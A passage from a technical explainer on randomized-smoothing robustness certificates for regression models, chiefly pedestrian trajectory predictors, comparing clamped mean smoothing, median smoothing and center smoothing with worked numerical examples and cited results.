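The third step works because s is strictly increasing and therefore has an inverse. Clamping has no inverse because it turns every output above u into u. The final interval is finite even though nobody has assumed a largest possible output.

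With c = 0 and k = 2 metres, the certified interval is ±1.6 metres for a smoothed prediction of 0, and it runs from 7.4 to 13.0 metres for a smoothed prediction of 10. The width at the centre is proportional to k, so a smaller scale gives a tighter interval there, but the new smoothed prediction can then be far from the ordinary average. If half of the noisy outputs are 0 and half are 20, the average is 10 metres, but squashing with k = 2 gives 2.2, because the sigmoid is almost flat at 20 and the size of a large output has little effect on the result. With k = 20 the result is 9.4, but the interval at the centre grows to ±16 metres. The user still has to choose a scale, which involves the same compromise as choosing the width of a clamping range.

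Sampling error causes more trouble here than with clamping. With 10,000 noisy copies and β = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin for p is 0.014. A smoothed prediction of 10 metres with k = 2 corresponds to p = 0.993, so adding the margin gives a number above 1. The interval for p therefore includes 1, which the inverse function converts to infinity, and the interval for the prediction has no upper end. Getting a finite upper end takes about 41,000 noisy copies for a single coordinate.

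## What does the certificate guarantee once outputs are clamped?

Clamping replaces the base model with a new model whose outputs lie between l and u. The mean-smoothing certificate is valid for this new model with any limits the user fixes in advance, even badly chosen ones. It gives no guarantee for the original model, and a certified prediction can still be far from the true value.

### A new model with a true range

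Let f be the base model and f_c the clamped one:

f_c(z) = min(u, max(l, f(z))).

The guarantee follows in three steps.

1. For every input z, including paths that no pedestrian could walk, f_c(z) lies between l and u. This is true by construction and needs no evidence about f.
2. The certificate assumes only that the outputs being averaged lie between two known limits, and the outputs of f_c do.
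3. The certificate therefore holds for the smoothed clamped predictor g_c(x) = E[f_c(x + e)], where e is the Gaussian noise.

The second step works because the theorem holds for any base function with values between two numbers a and b, as Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*. The function need not be accurate or even continuous, and the user can choose a and b by any method.

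A certificate is still valid when the clamping limits are absurd. If someone mistakenly sets l = 100 and u = 101 metres for a coordinate whose outputs never exceed 50, every noisy output becomes 100. The smoothed prediction is then 100 for every input, and the certified interval shrinks to a single point. The certificate holds because no input change can move this prediction, but the prediction is useless.

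Using the formula without clamping is a worse mistake, because the certificate can then be false. Suppose a model outputs 10,000 metres on a half-space that contains one in 10,000 noisy copies of x, and 0 everywhere else. Its average at x is 1 metre. With assumed limits of −10 and 10 metres and R/σ = 0.5, the formula puts the average below 4.7 metres for every input change within the radius. But moving the input by the full radius towards the half-space raises the average to 6.4 metres. A sample of 100 noisy copies would rarely reveal the problem, because it would rarely include a 10,000-metre output.

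### How far clamping moves the average

An output above u loses f − u when it is clamped, an output below l gains l − f, and all others stay the same. Averaging over the noise gives the difference between the unclamped and the clamped mean:

E[f] − E[f_c] = E[(f − u)⁺] − E[(l − f)⁺],

where f stands for f(x + e), and (a)⁺ equals a if a is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 99 per cent of the noisy outputs are 4 metres and 1 per cent are 40 metres. Clamping at 10 metres lowers the average by 0.30 metres, from 4.36 to 4.06, because it takes 30 metres off 1 per cent of the outputs. If the lower limit is −10 metres, the certified interval runs from about 0.3 to 7.0 metres.

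The unclamped average lies inside that interval only by chance. If the rare outputs were 400 metres instead of 40, the clamped model and its certified interval would be the same, but the unclamped average would be 7.96 metres, which is outside the interval even before the input changes. If those rare outputs fill a half-space, an input change within the radius can raise their share from 1 to 3.4 per cent, which raises the unclamped average to 17.4 metres but the clamped average to only 4.2 metres.

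The same example shows that the outputs must be clamped before they are averaged. Averaging the raw outputs and then clamping the result gives 7.96 metres at x. From this value, the formula gives an upper end of 9.2 metres. But after the input change, the average of 17.4 metres is clamped to 10, which is above the certified upper end. The algorithm of Bahari and colleagues avoids this error because it clamps each noisy output first.

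A user who wants a guarantee for the unclamped average would need to bound the gap at x and at every input within the radius. The mean-smoothing formula can bound how often clamping changes an output, because the share of outputs outside [l, u] is itself the average of a function with values 0 and 1. If 1 per cent of the noisy outputs at x are outside the range, at most 3.4 per cent are outside at any input within the radius. If 100 noisy copies of x all give outputs inside the range, one can be 95 per cent confident that the share outside is below 3 per cent at x, and hence below about 8 per cent at every input within the radius. But this does not limit how much clamping changes an output, because a single output can lie any distance outside the range.

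The user therefore needs a further assumption about extreme outputs. A lemma in *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026), which studies the clipping of noisy gradients during training, shows that if the average of f² is at most M², clamping to between −λ and λ moves the mean by at most M²/λ. In the example with outputs of 4 and 40 metres, the average of f² is 31.8, so the bound at λ = 10 is 3.2 metres, about ten times the true gap. Since (|f| − 2λ)² is never negative, |f| − λ is at most f²/(4λ), which improves the bound to M²/(4λ), or 0.8 metres. Either bound requires the user to know an M that holds for every input within the radius, and a finite sample cannot prove such a limit for an unbounded output.

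The gap disappears when the noisy outputs are symmetric about the middle of the range, because the amount clamping subtracts from outputs above u then equals the amount it adds to outputs below l. *Robust Ensemble Guidance for Scientific Inverse Problems* (2026) uses this fact for clipped residuals. It also proves that clamping never increases the variance, since two clamped outputs are never further apart than the originals. The average of 100 clamped outputs therefore varies no more from one set of noise samples to the next than the average of 100 raw outputs.

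Sometimes the unclamped model has no finite average to compare with the clamped one. Suppose a model predicts when a pedestrian will reach a crossing by dividing the remaining distance by the person's observed speed. Gaussian noise can bring the speed arbitrarily close to zero, so the quotient has no finite mean. *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (2025) shows that clipping gives a finite mean and variance even when the noise has no finite mean. In such cases the clamped model has a mean, but there is no original mean for it to approximate.

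### Stable predictions can be wrong

A cyclist travelling at 6 metres per second covers 28.8 metres in 4.8 seconds. If a predictor clamps this displacement at 10 metres, its error is at least 18.8 metres, even if the base model predicted the cyclist's path perfectly. The certificate does not reveal this error. When practically every noisy output exceeds 10 metres, the certified interval again shrinks to a point, which is the best possible result when certificates are judged by interval width.

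With 100 noisy copies, a range of −10 to 10 metres and a failure probability of 0.05, Hoeffding's margin for sampling error widens the certified interval to 4.5–10 metres. The cyclist's true displacement is still almost 19 metres above its upper end. Extending the range to ±30 metres would allow a correct prediction, but the certified interval for someone standing still would then be ±11.5 metres.

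Smoothing can also make predictions stable but inaccurate without any clamping. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, averaged the raw outputs of vehicle trajectory predictors over 20 noisy copies of each input. Without smoothing, one of the predictors, ADAPT, had an average error of 0.54 metres over all predicted steps on recordings from German roundabouts. Attacks that could shift the observed path by up to 1 metre raised this to 0.75 metres. With noise of σ = 1 metre on the observed positions, the error barely changed under attack, from 3.54 metres to 3.57, but the error without an attack was more than six times as large as it was without smoothing. On a second dataset, from a driving simulator, the strongest attack reduced the error at the same noise level from 6.58 metres to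 5.72.

These are errors averaged over test scenes, not certificates, and they depend heavily on how the noise is added. When Schumann and colleagues applied weaker noise to the vehicle's control inputs, such as its acceleration, instead of to its positions, ADAPT's roundabout errors fell to 0.49 metres without an attack and 0.57 metres under the strongest attack. Smoothing therefore doesn't have to ruin accuracy, but checking whether it has requires comparing the predictions with the true paths.

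*TrajRS* (2026) certifies that predictions stay within a chosen distance of the true path, which is known only after the pedestrian has walked it. Zhang and Frank instead centre their certificate on the model's own prediction, so that a user can compute it when the prediction is made. The user then needs separate evidence that the prediction is correct, such as errors on a test set that includes cyclists and runners. The share of clamped outputs is also worth recording for each prediction, because if it is close to 100 per cent, the certified stability comes from the limit and is evidence of almost nothing about the model.

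### Ranges that move with the input

A user could avoid choosing between a wide range and a wrong prediction by giving each input its own narrow range. For example, they might clamp the noisy outputs to within 2 metres of f(x), the base model's prediction for the unaltered input. This range is 4 metres wide, and the formula gives a certified interval of ±0.77 metres in the middle of that range.

An attacker can defeat this certificate by moving the range. Suppose f(x) = 0 and nearly all noisy outputs are close to 0, but an input change of 10 centimetres reaches a point where f outputs 30 metres. The range now runs from 28 to 32 metres. The noisy outputs are still close to 0, so clamping raises them to 28, and the smoothed prediction jumps by 28 metres. The formula fails because it compares the averages of one function at two inputs. When the range moves, the predictor clamps differently at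 x and at x + δ, so the two averages are of different functions.

The same error has occurred in work on classifiers, with the noise level σ in place of the range. Several methods choose a separate σ for each input to get a larger certified radius. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that such methods "lack formal guarantees" if they use the standard formula. They also worked out how slowly σ must change for a certificate to be valid. For small colour images with 3,072 input numbers and a top-label probability of 0.999, no certificate of this kind can extend from one input to another if their noise levels differ by more than about 5 per cent. In so many dimensions, noise vectors of different σ have clearly different lengths, so the two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap. A changing output range doesn't cause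 this problem, because the noise stays the same.

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, restore the guarantee by storing each input the system has classified, along with its label and certified region. When a new input gets a different label from a stored one, the system uses the stored label if the new input falls inside the stored region. If the new input falls outside but the two regions overlap, the system shrinks the new region. They never found such a conflict in their experiments. The method does not transfer directly to regression, where almost any two inputs have different outputs and the system would have to reconcile intervals instead of labels.

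*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) instead keeps the noise settings chosen for x when it certifies the inputs around x. The resulting theorem is sound for a predictor whose settings stay fixed. A deployed system, however, receives only x + δ, not x. If it chooses settings for x + δ, it runs a different predictor from the one the theorem covers.

### A moving range with a valid certificate

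A range can safely follow the input if there is a known limit on how fast it moves. (The argument for this is a derivation from the mean-smoothing certificate, not a result taken from a paper.) Let c(x) = w·x be a simple reference prediction for one coordinate, where w is a fixed list of weights. Instead of clamping the whole output, one clamps the residual, the difference between the output and the reference:

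g_r(x) = c(x) + E[clamp(f(x + e) − c(x))].

The limits l and u now apply to the residual and are the same for every input. This is equivalent to clamping f(x) to the range from c(x) + l to c(x) + u.

1. Freeze this range at its position for x. The frozen range is the same for all inputs, so the mean-smoothing formula applies. Let A and B be the lower and upper ends of the interval it gives.
2. For the input x + δ, the actual range is the frozen range shifted by c(x + δ) − c(x) = w·δ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this shift is at most ‖w‖R in either direction.
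3. Shifting both limits by some distance changes each clamped output by at most that distance, and therefore changes the average by at most ‖w‖R.

The certified interval for g_r runs from A − ‖w‖R to B + ‖w‖R. The reference can be nonlinear, as long as there is a proven limit on how far an input change of size R can move it. The base model's own prediction has no such limit, which is why the range centred on f(x) failed.

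For walking paths, an obvious reference is the step-repeating predictor from the earlier examples. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019) calls it the constant velocity model and describes it as simple but effective. If x₀ is the last observed position in one coordinate and x₋₁ the one before it, the prediction 12 steps ahead is

c(x) = x₀ + 12(x₀ − x₋₁) = 13x₀ − 12x₋₁.

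With R = 0.1 metres, these weights give √(13² + 12²) × 0.1 ≈ 1.77 metres per coordinate, which is the earlier figure of almost 1.8 metres.

Suppose the residual limits are ±4 metres and the average residual is 0. The mean-smoothing formula gives ±1.53 metres, and adding 1.77 metres makes the certified interval ±3.30 metres. This is narrower than the ±5.61 metres from the physical limit of 3 metres per second. The steady cyclist is no longer a problem either, because the reference is 28.8 metres and the residual only has to correct it. The residual limits could be as wide as ±10 metres before the certified interval exceeded the one from the physical limit.

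The reference contributes more than half of the ±3.30 metres, and a less sensitive reference contributes less. The table compares three references for the final position, where x₋₈ is the first of the nine observed positions.

| Reference | Formula | Added to each side (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Last observed position | x₀ | 0.10 |
| Average velocity over all 8 observed steps | 2.5x₀ − 1.5x₋₈ | 0.29 |
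| Velocity of the last step | 13x₀ − 12x₋₁ | 1.77 |

The average velocity adds only 0.29 metres, but it responds slowly when someone turns or starts to run, so the residual may need a wider range. Even with residual limits of ±6 metres, its certified interval is only ±2.59 metres. Which reference gives the narrowest interval at acceptable accuracy depends on how people move in the scenes.

A fixed range cuts off predictions of fast movement, whereas clamping the residual around a constant-velocity reference cuts off predictions of sudden changes in speed or direction. Suppose the cyclist brakes and covers only 10 metres instead of 28.8. With residual limits of ±4 metres, the predictor cannot output less than 24.8 metres, so it is wrong by at least 14.8 metres, even if the base model predicted the braking. For a self-driving car, a person who suddenly stops or turns may matter more than one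 who keeps moving fast.

For ordinary movement, the residual construction tends to distort the average less. *Clipped or Unclipped?* also bounds the effect of clipping only the deviations from the mean. In that bound, M measures the spread of the values instead of their overall size. A reference close to the average output has a similar effect. If the base model and the reference both repeat the last step, the residuals under noise are symmetric about 0. Limits of ±4 metres at σ = 0.2 then alter about a quarter of the noisy outputs without changing their average.

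*Injecting Knowledge in Data-driven Vehicle Trajectory Predictors* (2021) already limits residuals in trajectory prediction, though to improve accuracy rather than to certify robustness. It builds a reference path for a vehicle from the lanes of the road. A neural network learns a correction to this path, which the system limits before combining the two. Certifying such a predictor would also require a limit on how far a small input change can move the reference path. This limit may be hard to find near a junction, where moving the vehicle a few centimetres could assign it to a different lane.

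### Fixing the range in advance

The user must fix l and u, or the residual limits, before seeing the test input. These values may depend on the training data, because the training data are the same for x and x + δ, but not on the noisy outputs for the test input. The user therefore cannot take the smallest and largest of those outputs as the range.

In the earlier example, 99 per cent of the model's noisy outputs are 4 metres and 1 per cent are 40. In 37 per cent of samples of 100 outputs, every output is 4, so the observed range is a single number and the formula gives a certified interval of zero width. A sample at the same input that contains both values gives a range from 4 to 40. A range taken from the sample also changes with the input, and it invalidates Hoeffding's margin, which requires limits that do not depend on the sampled values. The results for clipped averages in *Robust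 Ensemble Guidance for Scientific Inverse Problems* likewise assume a threshold chosen independently of the samples.

Clamping also depends on the input if the user tries several ranges on a test input and keeps the one that gives the narrowest interval. The user can instead compare ranges on separate validation data and use the best one for all test inputs.

Someone who can alter the training data can still affect a range that was fixed in advance. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) shows how much certificates can depend on these data. Its attack added manipulated images with correct labels to a classifier's training set and cut the average certified radius of a chosen class by more than 30 per cent. The attack also worked on models with other architectures and certified training methods.

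With adaptive clamping, an attacker may not need such careful optimisation. One training path with an extreme prediction widens the range for every future input, as the faulty prediction of 60 metres did in the earlier example. The certificate remains valid but may be too loose to be useful. Applying a physical limit as well as the recorded one reduces this effect. If the user caps the range at ±14.4 metres, the upper limit in that example can rise only from 9 to 14.4 metres, not to 60.

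### Certifying 24 coordinates together

If the user knew the averages of all 24 coordinates exactly, all 24 certified intervals would hold simultaneously without any correction, because each covers every input change within the radius. But the user has to estimate the averages, so any interval could be wrong. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, there is a 71 per cent chance that at least one of the 24 is wrong.

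The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the failure probability β by the number of intervals. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so 24 intervals with a failure probability of β/24 each are all correct with probability at least 1 − β. All 24 coordinates of a predicted path come from the same noisy copies, so their errors are dependent. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which applies the correction to the classes of a classifier, notes that it remains valid for dependent tests.

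Dividing β among the coordinates widens Hoeffding's margin only moderately, because the margin depends on β only through a logarithm. At β = 0.05, keeping the margin unchanged for 24 coordinates takes 1.86 times as many noisy copies as for one. A user who needs only the final position can divide β by 2 instead of 24, which reduces the margin from 3.7 metres to 3.0 with 100 copies and a range of 20 metres. The shares can also be unequal, so later steps, which have wider ranges, could receive more of β than earlier ones.

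*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) deals with a much larger version of this problem because it certifies the label of every pixel in an image. Besides Bonferroni, it uses the Holm correction, which sorts the N tests from strongest to weakest evidence. The first must pass at level β/N, the next at β/(N − 1), and so on until one fails. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) calls Holm strictly better than Bonferroni for suitable tests. Holm suits a regressor if the user has set a tolerance for each coordinate and only wants to know which coordinates stay within it. Bonferroni is simpler for reporting the intervals themselves.

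Neither correction covers repeated predictions unless the user includes them in the count. A car that predicts one pedestrian's path ten times per second makes 36,000 predictions an hour. With β = 0.05 for each complete path, an average of up to 1,800 of these certificates could be wrong. Dividing β among every coordinate of all 36,000 paths requires about 4.7 times as many noisy copies as certifying a single coordinate once with the same margin.

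## Does taking the median remove the need for a range?

Taking the median removes the need for a range if the distribution of the noisy outputs is known exactly. Median smoothing summarises those outputs by their median instead of their average, so its certified interval is finite even when the outputs have no limits. In practice, the user estimates the interval from a sample, and the estimate can be infinite if the certification radius is too large for the number of noisy copies of the input. Imposing a range then makes the interval finite but not informative.

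### From shares to quantiles

*Detection as Regression* introduced median smoothing for object detectors. The outputs of a regressor may be unbounded, but the share of them at or below a given threshold y always lies between 0 and 1. Write this share as

A(x) = P[f(x + e) ≤ y].

The share of noisy outputs at or below y is the average of a function that equals 1 where f outputs at most y and 0 elsewhere, so the mean-smoothing certificate applies to it with l = 0 and u = 1. Let q_p(x) be the p-quantile of the noisy outputs at x, which is the smallest number with at least a share p of the outputs at or below it. The upper limit follows in three steps.

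1. Choose the threshold y = q_p(x) with p = Φ(R/σ). By definition, A(x) is at least Φ(R/σ).
2. An input change of size at most R can lower this share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(A(x)) − R/σ) at worst, which is at least Φ(0) = 1/2.
3. At least half of the noisy outputs at x + δ are therefore at or below y, so their median is too.

The same argument for −f gives the lower limit. If g(x) is now the median of the noisy outputs, the certificate is

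q_Φ(−R/σ)(x) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ q_Φ(R/σ)(x).

(If exactly half of the outputs lie on each side of a gap, the median is not unique. *Detection as Regression* uses two slightly different definitions of a quantile to cover such cases.)

With R/σ = 0.5, the certified interval runs from the 30.9 per cent quantile to the 69.1 per cent quantile. The most extreme 30 per cent of outputs on either side have no influence on it. In the earlier example, 99 per cent of the noisy outputs were 4 metres and 1 per cent were 40. Both quantiles are 4 metres, so the median cannot move within the radius, whether the rare outputs are 40 metres or 40,000. The median also exists for models whose noisy outputs have no finite average, such as the one that divided a distance by a noisy speed.

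The median certificate is exact for the step-repeating predictor. The predictor's noisy outputs are normally distributed, so the two quantiles lie half a standard deviation, or 1.77 metres, on either side of the prediction. An input change of 0.1 can move the coordinate that far. Mean smoothing with a range of 20 metres gave a looser bound of ±3.83 metres.

### What the method certified in object detection

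An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. *Detection as Regression* treats the four numbers that locate a box and the label as five separate outputs, and certifies each by median smoothing. A detection counts as certifiably correct if the label cannot change and every box within the certified limits has an overlap with the true box of more than 0.5, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

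Detectors return lists of varying length and order, so the third box may contain a dog in one noisy copy of the image and a car in the next. The method therefore sorts the boxes by location and groups them by label and by region of the image. It fills missing entries with infinity, which would make an average infinite but can still leave the median finite.

The experiments used the detector YOLOv3 on 5,000 images of everyday scenes, with σ = 0.25, R = 0.36 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. Smoothing lowered the average precision, a score that combines missed and false detections, from 48.7 to 32 per cent. The certified average precision, a lower limit on the score under any attack within the radius R, was only 4.2 per cent. This is partly because R/σ is 1.44, which puts the limits at the 7.5 and 92.5 per cent quantiles, so even fairly rare outputs affect them. An attack on the smoothed detector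 reduced the share of objects it found by 1.1 per cent. The attack may have been weak, but *Detection as Regression* takes the gap as a sign that the bound is loose.

Later work applies the same certificate to other scores. For example, *FS-IQA* (2025) uses it for models that rate image quality, and adds the noise to the model's internal features rather than to the image.

### Limits from a finite sample

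The user doesn't know the two quantiles exactly and has to estimate safe limits for them from the model's outputs on n noisy copies of the input. These outputs, sorted from smallest to largest, are K₁ to Kₙ. For the upper limit, the user then needs a k for which K_k is almost certainly at or above the quantile q_p.

K_k falls below q_p only if at least k of the n outputs do. Each output falls below q_p with probability at most p, independently of the others, so the failure probability is at most

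P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k),

where Bin(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p. This holds for every distribution of outputs, and it needs neither a range nor a normal approximation.

With n = 100 and R/σ = 0.5, p is 0.6915. The probability of at least 78 successes is then 3.24 per cent, which exceeds the 2.5 per cent failure probability allowed for each side. The probability of at least 79 is 1.88 per cent, so the upper limit is the 79th smallest output and, by symmetry, the lower limit is the 22nd.

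The corresponding sum in *Detection as Regression* runs from 1 to k, but it should run from 0 to k − 1. In this example, the printed sum selects the 78th output, which fails too often. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) print the same sum in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*. The error hardly matters with the 2,000 and 10,000 noisy copies that these papers use, but it matters with 100.

For the step-repeating predictor, the 22nd and 79th outputs typically lie about 2.8 metres on either side of the prediction. Mean smoothing with the same 100 copies, the same total failure probability and a range of 20 metres gave about ±6.0 metres. With 10,000 copies, the figures are about ±1.9 metres for the median and ±4.1 metres for the mean.

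The Bonferroni correction for all 24 coordinates, with two limits each, moves the limits out to the 17th and 84th outputs. For a single coordinate, the upper limit moves from the 79th output to the 86th if it also covers the sampling error of the deployed prediction, with another 2.5 per cent chance of failure on the upper side.

As with the mean, Bahari and colleagues take the limits directly from the sample quantiles and add no margin for sampling error. If a user takes the 70th smallest of 100 outputs as the upper limit at R/σ = 0.5, that limit is below the true quantile in 47.5 per cent of samples.

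### When the sample is too small

The largest output in the sample, Kₙ, is the highest upper limit the sample can supply. It falls below the true quantile only when all n outputs do, which has probability Φ(R/σ)ⁿ. If that probability exceeds the permitted failure probability, no output in the sample is a safe upper limit. With n = 100 and a permitted failure probability of 2.5 per cent, this happens when R/σ is above about 1.80. Certifying all 24 coordinates together lowers that threshold to about 1.50.

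| R/σ | Quantile for the upper limit | Upper limit from 100 copies | Fewest copies for a finite limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 79th smallest | 10 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 92nd smallest | 22 |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 99th smallest | 54 |
| 2 | 97.7% | none | 161 |
| 3 | 99.9% | none | 2,731 |

*Detection as Regression* defines an extra output Kₙ₊₁ = ∞ for this case, so the certified interval has no upper end. For the lower end, it sets K₀ = 0 because image coordinates cannot be negative, so it already uses a natural limit as a fallback. A user who imposes a range [l, u] can do the same at both ends by setting K₀ = l and Kₙ₊₁ = u.

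The interval is then finite, but it is the entire range, which clamping guarantees without a certificate. Mean smoothing is only slightly better here. With R/σ = 2, 100 copies, a range from −10 to 10 metres and a sample average of 0, it certifies ±9.8 metres. The user can check whether the sample is large enough before running the model, because that depends only on n, R/σ and the failure probability. At the noise levels Bahari and colleagues used, R/σ is between 0.25 and 1.25, and 100 copies are enough.

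### Clamping and the median

A median certificate is the same whether the user clamps the outputs before or after taking the median. Clamping never reverses the order of two numbers, so if a ≤ b and c is the clamping function, then c(a) ≤ c(b). If the outputs K₁ to Kₙ are in ascending order, the clamped outputs are too, and the k-th smallest is c(K_k). This applies to the sample median and both certified limits.

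Clamping affects the exact quantiles in the same way. For any threshold t with l ≤ t < u, a clamped output is at most t if and only if the original output is, so both have the same probability of being at most t. Clamping therefore leaves a quantile inside the range unchanged and moves one outside it to the nearest limit.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) proves that shifting and rescaling each coordinate also commutes with both the exact and the sample median. A user can therefore convert metres to pixels before or after smoothing and get the same result.

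Clamping thus leaves a median certificate unchanged as long as the limits lie outside the certified interval. If the unclamped interval is −2.8 to 2.8 metres, it stays the same whether the range is ±14.4 or ±1,000 metres, whereas the same increase in range would make the mean-smoothing interval about 70 times as wide. A user who wants a finite fallback can set limits wide enough that they never alter a plausible prediction, even for the fast cyclist.

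The proof requires the median to be one of the outputs. With an even number of outputs, many programs instead report the average of the two middle values, and clamping before or after averaging can then give different results. If the middle values are 4 and 40 metres and u = 10, averaging first gives 22, which clamping reduces to 10, while clamping first gives 7. The algorithm in *Detection as Regression* avoids this problem by taking the 50th smallest of 100 outputs.

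### Gaps between clusters

Bahari and colleagues found narrower certified bounds with the median than with the mean on walking paths, but the median can do worse when the outputs form separate clusters. Suppose a pedestrian approaches a fork. The model predicts a final position 6 metres to the left in 45 per cent of the noisy copies and 6 metres to the right in the other 55 per cent. The median is 6 metres to the right. The 30.9 per cent quantile is on the left and the 69.1 per cent quantile is on the right, so the certified interval is 12 metres wide and consists almost entirely of positions that the model never predicts.

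This interval is tight, because a small input change could move enough outputs to the left to make the median jump by 12 metres. The mean changes less. With a range of ±10 metres, its exact certified interval runs from −3.3 to 4.4 metres, but the smoothed prediction is then 0.6 metres to the right, between the two paths, where none of the model's outputs fall.

Sampling makes the problem more common. If only 25 per cent of outputs fall in the left cluster, both exact quantiles are in the right cluster and the certified interval has zero width. But with 100 noisy copies, the lower limit is the 22nd smallest output, which is in the left cluster in about four samples out of five.

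*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) splits the output space into one region per cluster and certifies boxes inside the regions. The certified set is the union of these boxes, which leaves out the gap between clusters. The certificate bounds the probability that an output falls in this union.

### Paths that the model never predicted

For a single output, the median is always a value that the model produced or came arbitrarily close to. *Detection as Regression* mentions this as an advantage over the mean, because when a detector alternates between two boxes, the median is one of them rather than a blend. This holds for two boxes because the median of every coordinate comes from the more frequent box. With three or more alternatives, the medians of different coordinates can come from different predictions.

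Suppose a third of the noisy outputs place the pedestrian 6 metres straight ahead, a third 6 metres to the left and a third 6 metres to the right. The sideways coordinates are 0, −6 and 6, and the forward coordinates are 6, 0 and 0, so both medians are 0. The smoothed prediction is therefore that the pedestrian stands still, even though every noisy output has the pedestrian moving 6 metres.

The result also depends on how the axes are drawn. If they are turned by 45 degrees, the three positions become (4.2, 4.2), (−4.2, 4.2) and (4.2, −4.2). The median of each coordinate is now 4.2, so the same outputs give a prediction that the pedestrian walks straight ahead. In a full path, the median is also taken separately at each of the 12 steps, so the smoothed path can switch from one predicted path to another partway through.

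The certificate is still valid, but a planner that relies on the path itself may brake or swerve in response to a movement that was in none of the model's outputs.

### Center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) certifies the whole output at once. The user chooses how to measure the distance d between outputs, for example as the largest gap between two paths at any time step. The smoothed prediction g(x) is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, where a ball is the set of all outputs within a given distance of its centre. A few distant outputs do not affect this ball, so the method needs no range.

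Suppose that for every input change δ of size at most R, the ball of radius ρ around g(x) contains more than half of the noisy outputs at x + δ. Then g(x + δ) is within 2ρ of g(x) for every such δ.

1. The smallest ball at x + δ contains at least half of the outputs there, and the ball around g(x) contains more than half. The shares add up to more than 1, so some output y lies in both.
2. The smallest ball has a radius of at most ρ, since the ball around g(x) already contains enough outputs.
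3. The distance from g(x) to y is at most ρ, and so is the distance from y to g(x + δ). By the triangle inequality, the total is at most 2ρ.

The method used for the median also gives ρ. An output either lies in a given ball or does not, so it is enough for the ball to contain slightly more than a share Φ(R/σ) of the noisy outputs at x.

Center smoothing's guarantee is loose because ρ reflects how widely the outputs scatter, even if the centre hardly moves. The final positions predicted by the step-repeating predictor scatter with a standard deviation of 3.54 metres in each coordinate. A ball containing 69.1 per cent of them has a radius of 5.4 metres, so the certificate allows a shift of 10.9 metres, while the true maximum is 1.77. Median smoothing gives a box of ±1.77 metres in each coordinate, whose corners are 2.5 metres from the prediction. As R shrinks to zero, the median's interval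 does too, but center smoothing's certified shift never falls below 8.3 metres because the ball always has to contain half of the outputs.

Computational limits weaken the guarantee further. Finding the smallest ball is NP-complete for some distances, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. The model actually predicted this output, so it cannot be an invented path, but the radius around it can be twice the optimal one, and the guaranteed bound loosens from 2ρ to 3ρ. For a measure of visual similarity between images that satisfies only a weaker form of the triangle inequality, the factor is 10.

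The user also needs many more noisy copies. By default, Kumar and Goldstein draw 10,000 to find the centre and a million to find the radius, and each certificate took one to three minutes. The procedure abstains if a fresh sample does not confirm the centre. It also fails if R/σ is too large for the sample, as median smoothing does, and with their sampling margins this happens earlier. With 100 copies for each step, a total failure probability of 5 per cent and enough slack to avoid frequent abstentions, the largest possible ratio is about 0.57. (The binomial limit for the median would work for the radius too, and would raise this to about 1.3.)

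Center smoothing works well when the outputs scatter little compared with the accuracy the user needs. Kumar and Goldstein tested it on a face detector with R/σ = 2. For the median of 50 test images, they certified that the box for an attacked image overlaps the original box by at least 80 per cent at radii up to 0.5. They also compared center smoothing with a mean-smoothing bound on networks that reconstruct images, whose pixel values have a natural range. Center smoothing gave tighter certificates at every radius, but the mean-smoothing bound they used was based only on the range, not on the outputs near the particular input.

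A user who cares about a single quantity can avoid mixing coordinates more simply by computing that quantity for each noisy copy and certifying its median. Jiang and colleagues did this for 30-bit watermarks hidden in images. Certifying the median share of correctly decoded bits gave better guarantees than certifying each bit separately, which they attribute to correlations between the bits. For a self-driving car, the quantity could be the smallest distance between the pedestrian's predicted path and the car's planned one. This distance has no upper limit, but its median can be certified without one, and the user gets one certified interval instead of 24.

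## How well did clamping work in pedestrian trajectory prediction?

Clamping made mean smoothing possible for predicted walking paths, but the certified boxes were considerably larger than with median smoothing, which needs no clamping. Bahari and colleagues compared the two and used the median for the rest of their experiments, so most of their published results are for certificates without an imposed range. The CVPR 2025 version of their paper has a new denoiser and a new way of certifying models that predict several paths, and its results replace those of the 2024 preprint.

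### From a noisy path to a certified box

The smoothed predictor works as follows.

1. Add Gaussian noise to the 18 observed coordinates, 100 times.
2. Pass each noisy path through a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the noise.
3. Run the trajectory predictor on each cleaned path.
4. For mean smoothing only, apply adaptive clamping to each of the 24 output coordinates.
5. Take the mean or median of each coordinate and compute its certified interval. The two intervals at each time step form a box.

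The certificate remains valid with the denoiser because the theorem holds for any base model, and the denoiser and predictor together form one.

The denoiser is a small diffusion model. During training, Bahari and colleagues add noise to real paths in steps, and the network learns to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. When the denoiser runs, the noise level σ determines how many steps it undoes. The denoiser learns what walking paths generally look like and is trained without the predictor, so the same denoiser can be used with several predictors.

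### Data, predictors and measures

Bahari and colleagues smoothed four predictors and tested them on Trajnet++, a benchmark that combines three collections of pedestrian positions recorded in crowded places. Social-Force follows fixed rules, including some for avoiding collisions, while the other three, D-Pool, AutoBot and EqMotion, are neural networks.

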